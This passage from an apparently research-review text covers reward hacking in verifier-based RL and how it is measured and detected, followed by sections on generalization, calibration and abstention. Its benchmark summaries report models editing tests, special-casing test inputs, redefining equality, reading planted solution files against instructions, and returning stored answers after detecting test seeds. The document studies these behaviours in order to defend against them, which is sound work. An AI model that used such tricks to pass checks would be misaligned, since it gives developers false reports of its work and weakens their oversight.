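Moya and colleagues also work out when exploitation gets worse. Divide all answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the first two groups, $p$ the share of answers accepted, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group $S$, let $\bar s_S$ be the gradient of its log probability, i.e. the change to the weights that would make the group more common fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then

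$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

and the share of accepted errors grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Leakage is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Hack bias is never negative, and it gets stronger as accepted errors become more common, so exploitation can feed on itself.

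The simplest case is a single prompt with one answer in each group, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the wrong answers' share of accepted answers grows only if it is already above half. If the policy gives the answer 72 in 30% of its attempts and 84 in 20%, training reduces 84's share of accepted answers. With the two rates swapped, training increases it. In a real network, where answers share weights, leakage can take any value and the threshold can be much lower. In one of the toy problems that Moya and colleagues simulated, the share grew from 30%, and correctness rose before falling. Correctness rose throughout when the share started at 10% and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

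Developers can't use the condition to detect exploitation, because computing it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. But it shows why a small number of correctness labels can be so valuable. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying it earned full reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They then repeated the training, this time auditing accepted answers for actual correctness and using the errors they found to guide the updates. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

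That model had been fine-tuned to produce, equally often, correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted. This made both easy to find, and the audits were never mistaken. Real audits take more work. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a developer has to check 59 at random for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Tracking a change takes far more checking. In the invented example from earlier, reliably detecting the rise from 8% to 11% in the wrong share of accepted answers would take about 1,500 audited answers at each checkpoint. Most practical methods therefore replace the human auditor with something cheaper.

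### A stricter second verifier

A better verifier that is too slow or expensive to use in training can substitute for ground truth. Scoring the same answers with it and the training verifier gives an estimate of the verifier gap, as long as the better verifier's scores are close to the truth.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a grading model decides which criteria the answer meets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three newer models from different companies as the reference panel.

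To separate what training was teaching from what the policy already did, they looked only at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but hadn't credited at the previous one, 25 steps before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

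With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Requiring a unanimous panel makes these figures conservative. The panel can still be wrong, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't picking up errors faster. Suppose one interval brings 60 real improvements and 40 wrong credits, and a later one brings 20 and 40. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because there are fewer real improvements. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are better evidence of harm. The model trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong grader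 kept improving through the last checkpoint.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or was merely on the right topic. A second verifier with the same blind spots would miss such errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. A small drop means the policy already behaves as if it had read the rubric. In all four runs, this measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the measure would be the same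 whichever accepted answers were right. It presumably works because the model's own standard for a good answer resembles the panel's, and four runs in one set-up are weak evidence that this holds elsewhere.

No grader can detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

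### Renaming the objects in a task

On some tasks, a mechanical check can detect exploitation without a better judge. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. In a minimal version, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to state a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and checks that it gives the correct direction for each one.

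A model can pass that check without finding any rule if it just lists each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". To catch this, the researchers rename the trains and cars, so that train0 becomes t1, and keep the colours and directions the same. The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, and count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

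GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts the longer it reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250 tasks: really solved | Hardest 250 tasks: passed the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| medium | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| high | 84 | 44% | 68% |

(The counts by difficulty for high effort add up to 83.) More reasoning helped the model solve more tasks, but the original verifier would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. Some shortcuts were also disguised as rules, for example "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car1_1 or …".

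Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the other models they tested took any. But two RLVR-trained models, both from the OLMo 3 family, also took none, and the researchers had to guess how developers had trained the closed models. At 32 billion parameters, OLMo 3 took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, took 13.

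A training experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. The two scores separated at around step 250 in the first run and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, but they stayed together in the second run.

All of this evidence comes from a single benchmark of logic puzzles. The method requires a change that keeps the right answer valid but breaks the shortcut, and such a change isn't obvious for many tasks. The method also misses shortcuts that don't depend on names. For example, a rule that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars would still pass after the renaming, even if it were no more general than the list.

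### Testing the verifier before training

Finding a verifier's errors takes fewer resources before training than after a policy has learned to exploit them. Zhang audited leaky programming tests and showed that a check before training can predict where the tests will accept wrong solutions.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests verifiers by fuzzing, a software engineering method in which testers feed a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are wrong answers that look right in various ways. For the cube problem, one might mention 72 and then conclude 84. Ray runs each answer through the original verifier and a stricter version. An answer that only the original verifier accepts points to a bug. A mathematics verifier that took the first number in the response accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to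 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

Ray wrote these buggy verifiers on purpose, along with the strict ones that got perfect scores, so the percentages are weak evidence about verifiers in use. The tests of existing software are more informative. math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all cases where the right number appeared in the text without being marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, which checks structured data, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low rate of accepted errors is therefore meaningless unless we also know what share of answers the verifier could read. Ray didn't train a language model using any of these verifiers.

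For larger programming tasks, writing wrong answers by hand is impractical, so auditors use a language model as the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The attacker had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan set aside passing patches whose text matched the project's own fix, then ran the remaining patches and the project's fix on the same new inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch behaved differently from the fix.

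| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A stronger attacker more than doubles the rate, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The bottom row is closest to RLVR, because a policy in training doesn't see the real fix. The right-hand column is more reliable, since a patch that differs from the real fix only in cases the report never mentions may be a valid alternative. Comparing the patches with the real fix was also necessary, because 31% of Sonnet 5.5's supposed exploits reproduced that fix when the model couldn't see it.

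The share of tasks whose tests can be exploited doesn't show how often models exploit them. In a public training set, Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests but weren't identical to the real fix. A model review judged 6.9% of them wrong, including one that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the attacker found exploits for 8% of tasks, but when Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, only 12 (0.9%) were judged wrong. Both DeepSWE figures are lower bounds.

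Automatic repair was less successful. Language models wrote extra tests to block the exploits, but 62% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one configuration, the judging model classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1 repair. The main sample is small and covers only two projects. Claude models did nearly all of the attacking, test-writing and judging, so shared mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

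### Which verifier errors do damage?

Counting the errors a verifier accepts isn't enough to predict how much harm they will do, as the two equal-sized repairs in *Wrong the Same Way* showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* proposes measuring how often the verifier ranks a worse answer above a better one, because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group.

The study uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must identify which features caused the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true reward is high when the model cites the features that matter and leaves out the others.

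For pairs of explanations in which $a$ has a higher true reward than $b$, a verifier $V$ has selection error

$$s=\Pr\big[V(a)<V(b)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr\big[V(a)=V(b)\big]$$

The error $s$ is 0 for an exact verifier and 0.5 for a coin toss. Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets a true reward of 1, and one that adds five irrelevant features gets about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives both explanations the full reward, and this tie counts as half an error.

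The researchers measured the selection error of several faulty verifiers and then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each. The model's true reward was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
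| misreads 5% of citations at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| checks for missing features but not extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| misreads 15% of citations at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| checks that the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| misreads 30% of citations at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Selection error separates the verifiers that helped from those that did harm, but it doesn't rank the harmful ones well, partly because they fail in different ways. With the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough, the model learned to cite more and more of them. In the first of its two runs, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave every rollout full marks almost immediately, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update and the model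 drifted. Random misreadings weakened the training signal without giving the model anything to exploit.

Optimistic verifiers, which score answers too high on average, did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error. The researchers fitted a formula for this after seeing the results, then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. The same kinds of failure recurred. The verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough did harm in all 10 repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in 7 of them. Optimistic verifiers were again worse, but the size of the damage didn't replicate. It fell from 0.218 in the original runs to between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the difference.

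So a developer can use selection error as a warning, but can't use it to forecast how much performance a run will lose. Measuring it also requires knowing which answer in each pair is better, so in a less artificial task, people would have to label the pairs.

### Tasks that give exploitation away

Another approach is to build tasks in which exploitation is unmistakable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the description. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, a changed test might require 5. The model is instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong, so it can pass only by violating its instructions.

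When tasks were made impossible by changing one expected value in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of those built from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those built from short, self-contained problems. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognized particular test inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On one set of short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original tasks.

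*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) detects exploitation by planting a folder with the solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks and automatically recording any access to those files. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened them.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
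|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |

The second column matters most in practice, because a developer can't name an exploit that nobody has found yet. Gemini's increase after a general warning could easily be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

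The log proves that a model opened the files, but this is less clearly exploitation when nobody has told the model not to open them. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that models shouldn't explore it, but the note as they quote it only describes the folder's contents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The log also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the planted files.

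A low score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of a low score on the others. Roth and colleagues found that four of the models each exploited 78–100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench but no more than 2% on a third benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. These benchmarks also test finished models, so a developer would have to test checkpoints from before and after a particular RLVR run to find out whether it taught the behaviour.

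### Do detectors work on new kinds of exploit?

Every successful solution to an impossible task is a known exploit, so Zhong and colleagues used these solutions to test how well language models detect exploits. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of exploits on the short problems but only 42–65% on the problems built from SWE-bench. Some of the missed exploits came with plausible excuses, such as backward compatibility for code that gave outdated settings priority when the task asked for the opposite.

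*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets of exploits and honest answers and tested six language models as detectors on six of them. The best detector had an AUC of 0.962, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% on four of the datasets to 80.2% on the two that record long sessions of tool use. The four strongest detectors with complete results were all 11 to 16 points less accurate on those two. The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in many ways besides length, but developers most need detectors for long sessions. When the written reasoning of the model being checked was removed from the transcripts, one detector did worse and another did better.

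Training a detector on known exploits gave mixed results on unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but results varied by dataset: one rose from 0.745 to 0.984, and another fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997. A detector's score on familiar data is therefore a poor measure of how well it detects new kinds of exploits, which are the ones a training run is likely to produce.

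Even a good detector raises many false alarms when exploits are rare. The best one in this comparison wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers. If 1% of a run's rollouts were exploits and it caught 90% of them, only about one in five flagged rollouts would be an exploit. The detector would still help choose which rollouts a person should read, since a flagged rollout would be about 20 times as likely to be an exploit as one picked at random.

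## What happens to reasoning on tasks unlike the training problems?

New tasks can differ from the training problems a little or a lot. For a policy trained on the cube problem from the first section, the main distances are:

| Distance from the training problem | Example | Tests that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| same problem, new wording or numbers | the question describes a block of cheese, or asks for the answer in another format | reworded prompts, GSM-Symbolic |
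| harder or longer problem of the same kind | a 5×5×5 cube with more tunnels | longer inputs, more answers per problem |
| another domain | a logic puzzle or a program | Zebra puzzles, HumanEval |

A low score on a test unlike the training problems could mean that a newly learned skill doesn't transfer to it, or that training damaged an ability the model already had. To tell which, researchers need the model's score on the same test before reinforcement learning.

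### New wording

OLMo 2's gains on grade-school mathematics, described earlier, survived changes to the names and numbers in the problems. Models that answer questions about images seem more fragile. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models with GRPO on exam, medical and document questions, then replaced the instruction template in the prompt with others that meant the same. The table gives accuracy in percent for the older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with averages calculated from the published scores.

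| Benchmark | Untrained, usual template | Untrained, new templates | Trained, usual template | Trained, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| PathVQA (pathology images) | 43.0 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 41.4 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 64.7 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| average of all seven benchmarks | 49.9 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 |

With new templates, an average gain of 2.3 points turned into a small loss. For the newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gain shrank from 2.1 points to 0.5.

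More drastic changes to the questions had a larger effect on VQA-RAD. The untrained Qwen2.5 model went from 64.7% to 66.1%, while the trained one fell from 73.5% to 61.4%, so training made the model about 5 points worse on the altered questions. On MathVista, accuracy fell by 47 to 49 points for every version of both models because the changes turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. That drop has little to do with overfitting, which is clear only because the untrained models fell by about as much as the trained ones.

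Training with five templates instead of one cut the older model's average drop from 2.9 points to 1.1. Tang and colleagues' full method nearly eliminated the drop. Besides using several templates, it disturbs the model's internal representation of the instructions during training and uses a reward that separates wrong answers from badly formatted ones. Their experiments don't establish that either addition helps beyond varying the templates, which is much simpler.

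### Right counts and wrong solutions

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists of lengths that never occurred in training. In activity scheduling, the model gets a table of start and end times and has to pick the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it has to pick as many rows as possible, in order, with values that keep rising. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the solution is the last three rows.

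Each problem had exactly one best solution, so the researchers could check which rows the model chose as well as how many. The count alone is easy to guess. For almost every scheduling problem, even the untrained model gave the right count at least once in 256 attempts.

Training first rewarded only the count, and the model was scored on the most common of 256 answers to each test problem. In scheduling, the share of correct counts rose from about 24% to 68%, and the share with the right activities rose from 0.4% to 34%, so the model learned something that carried over to new lengths. On subsequences, it got the count right more often but was still poor at naming the rows. After a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave a number. A small bonus for keeping the required format preserved the length of its answers, but nearly all of them then contained Python code that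 the model didn't work through, up from 35% before training.

Two further tests for shallow shortcuts are less conclusive than they seem. The standard way to solve a scheduling problem is to sort the activities by end time, then take each one that fits. Models rewarded for naming the right activities did so in about 72% of their most common answers, and they often began with a list they described as sorted. Yet only about 2% of their responses contained a fully correct sorted list. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step doesn't reliably determine the schedule. But one misplaced activity makes a list count as wrong, even if that activity wouldn't have been chosen anyway. On average, the longest correctly ordered stretch covered about half of the activities or slightly less.

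In the second test, they used a statistical model to predict the language model's counts from features of the list, such as how often the values rise. It explained 74–87% of the variance in the trained models' answers and none of it for the untrained model. This doesn't prove that the trained models used shortcuts. The features included the results of simple search methods that often come close to the solution, so a model that solved every problem properly would be predictable too. The model rewarded for exact rows named the right rows at least five times as often as the model rewarded for counts, yet its answers were more predictable (78% versus 74%). The correct counts with wrong rows and the missing reasoning are better evidence of shortcuts.

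Rewarding the rows instead of the count helped on both tasks. Rewarding an intermediate step was riskier. When the model was rewarded only for sorting, it gave the sorted list as its final schedule, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task in which the model's method is easy to recognize. The prompt contains a short Python function and its output, a string of digits, and the model has to find several inputs that produce this output. For example, if each output digit is the difference between two neighbouring input digits, then 20, 31 and 42 all give 2. The model can work backwards from the output, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration.

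The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions with outputs of 4 to 6 digits, and each problem required two solutions. They tested it on six other functions, first at the same difficulty and then with more required solutions, longer outputs, or both. The hardest test used functions whose input and output differ in length, which never happened in training. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model from Google, classified the reasoning, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 samples.

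At the training difficulty, the model scored about 91% and used derivation 85% of the time. On the three harder test sets, it used derivation less than half the time. In most of its failures, it tried one string after another until it ran out of tokens. It still scored above 80% when the only change was that it had to find more solutions, but only 6% on the functions that change the length.

The researchers then replaced half of the training problems with functions that have only one possible input for each output. These were further from the test, which asks for several solutions, but results on the length-changing functions were much better, averaged over three runs:

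| Training problems | Accuracy | Responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| several possible inputs | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| half with several inputs, half with one | 21.7% | 93.3% |

The change of strategy explains only part of this improvement. Derivation became about twice as common, but accuracy quadrupled, so the model must also have become better at carrying out its derivations. When single-input problems made up three quarters of the mix, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate, because it made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't help, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

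How can a reward for the final answer favour one way of reasoning, when every token in a rollout gets the same advantage? Pang and Wang show that, with large groups, the expected update still depends on what each token contributes. Let $R$ be the reward, $p_t$ the policy's chance of success just before it writes token $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient of that token's log probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p_0)\,g_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)\,g_t\big]$$

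A token that doesn't change the chance of success is as likely to appear in accepted rollouts as in rejected ones, so the updates to its probability cancel out over many rollouts. A step that rules out many wrong inputs raises the chance of success, so training reinforces it. If only one string of $n$ digits is right, guessing succeeds once in $10^n$ attempts, so problems with a single correct input favour derivation more strongly. But this reasoning covers only the training prompts. If guessing works well enough on short strings, training does little to discourage it, and the model may fall back on it when the strings get longer.

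### From mathematics to other domains

Tan and colleagues, whose experiments on repeated prompts were described earlier, also tested how mathematics training affects other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 problems. Scores rose on four other mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME, but barely changed on HumanEval's programming problems or on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, some of the larger models got worse as training continued.

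The paper suggests that intensive mathematics training may damage other kinds of reasoning, but the evidence is thin. The test had only 200 puzzles, so one score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The decline also doesn't simply grow with model size, since the models singled out in the appendix have 14 billion parameters, not 72 billion. The answer format may also have affected the scores. The mathematics prompts required an answer in a box, while the puzzle prompts required a complete table written as structured data, so a trained model could solve a puzzle and still fail to write the solution in the required format.

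Other experiments found more transfer. Rahman and colleagues greatly improved one model's mathematics by training it on eight science problems. But test scores can easily exaggerate this kind of transfer. After the mixed training on string functions, Pang and Wang's model averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 35.1%. Nearly 90% of that gain came from three small tests, on which the trained model solved nine more problems in total.

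### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before they start reinforcement learning (RL). Chu and colleagues (2025) summarized the difference between the two stages as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the underlying result but found that it depends on when the supervised stage ends.

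The main example in "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" is a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. During supervised fine-tuning of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the new rule peaked around checkpoint 140 and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. An ordinary held-out test uses the training rule, so it would not have shown the decline.

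The researchers then started reinforcement learning from many different checkpoints. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40–80% of the training-type problems. Outside that range, the model succeeded or failed too consistently to learn much from the rewards. Even within that range, reinforcement learning generally didn't beat the best supervised checkpoint.

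When a problem has several solutions, each supervised training example raises the probability of one written solution at the expense of all others, including correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the verifier accepts any correct formula. This could explain why reinforcement learning helps with the card game, and it suggests that the advantage would be smaller on tasks with only one acceptable answer.

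A broader experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These are its scores on tests outside mathematics:

| Test | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
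| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

On average, reinforcement learning recovered 85% of the loss, but for a 3-billion-parameter model it recovered only 36%. Jin and colleagues chose the best supervised checkpoint by its performance on these out-of-distribution tests, so some of its lead is probably luck. Results also varied widely between tests. Scores on two knowledge tests ended well above their earlier peak, while instruction following dropped by 9 points in the supervised stage and didn't recover during reinforcement learning. Training directly on instruction constraints has its own side effects, including the drop in answer quality that Yoon and colleagues measured.

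In these experiments, reinforcement learning therefore protects or restores other abilities better than continued supervised training, if the model already succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. When Jin and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and the model lacked basic competence, reinforcement learning could lower out-of-distribution scores.

### Forgetting or a change of format?

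A model can lose points because it has forgotten how to solve a problem or because it now writes the answer in a form the verifier can't parse. An ordinary verifier gives 0 in both cases. Tang and colleagues' reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 when the answer can't be extracted. These categories are also useful in evaluation because they distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones.

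Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 45% while the share of answers the grader can't parse rises from 5% to 25%. Among the answers it can parse, accuracy falls only from 63% to 60%, so most of the drop is probably due to formatting. Confirming this requires reading the unparsed answers or scoring them with a more flexible extractor, because the model may be losing the format mainly on questions it can't solve. Another easy check is to add a worked example of the format to the prompt for both the untrained and trained models.

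Tracking formatting errors throughout training also helps. In the card game, these errors had levelled off by checkpoint 50, so they can't explain why accuracy under the new rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then fell. The model may have got worse at arithmetic, or it may have kept counting a king as 10 despite the instructions. Scoring its answers under the old card values would help show which happened.

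Mathematics training recovered most of the performance the model had lost on TruthfulQA, although it can hardly teach facts about common misconceptions. This quick recovery is further evidence that the model had probably kept that knowledge and temporarily stopped using it well.

### Overconfidence

Accuracy tests don't measure whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers take the confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it. They then sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

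$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,|a_m-c_m|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $a_m$ their accuracy and $c_m$ their average confidence. Counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy gives a measure of overconfidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The rise in overconfidence error is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but it is plausible because a reward for correctness does not penalize overconfidence.

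Training usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer responses. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that, without an entropy bonus, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. The proof by Lochab and colleagues described earlier shows that some optimal policies spread their probability over more than one.

One remedy has the model state a confidence $q$ and subtracts a penalty for miscalibration from the reward. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe an existing version,

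$$r=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average and stating 100% earns −0.40. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, this reward improved calibration but cost accuracy. They trace the conflict to the updates. If the more confident answers tend to be correct, making correct answers more likely also raises average confidence, just when an overconfident model needs to lower it. They therefore trained the reasoning on correctness and the stated confidence on calibration, with separate updates for the two parts of the response. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy matched ordinary GRPO, and the calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model.

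### Unanswerable questions

Guessing can raise a factual score, as an earlier section showed, but it does more harm when a question has no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), standard training reduced how often models refused to answer such mathematics problems, in some cases by 80% or more. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the refusal behaviour with little loss of accuracy.

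*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common reward that addresses the problem directly, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, so the model should answer only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda=3$ it is 75%. An ordinary verifier has $\lambda=0$, so the threshold is zero.

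Newer models still have this problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those that lacked necessary information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning models were relatively worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned versions. Some of the reasoning models learned from another model's outputs instead of through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

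Training specifically for abstention works even in small models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions, and *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that learning to refuse such questions didn't harm performance on other tasks. However, models sometimes note in their reasoning that information is missing and then give a definite answer anyway. Plain reinforcement learning made this less common but didn't eliminate it. An evaluation therefore has to score the final answer, even when the reasoning correctly identifies what is missing.

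## Which early signals predict how a training run will turn out?

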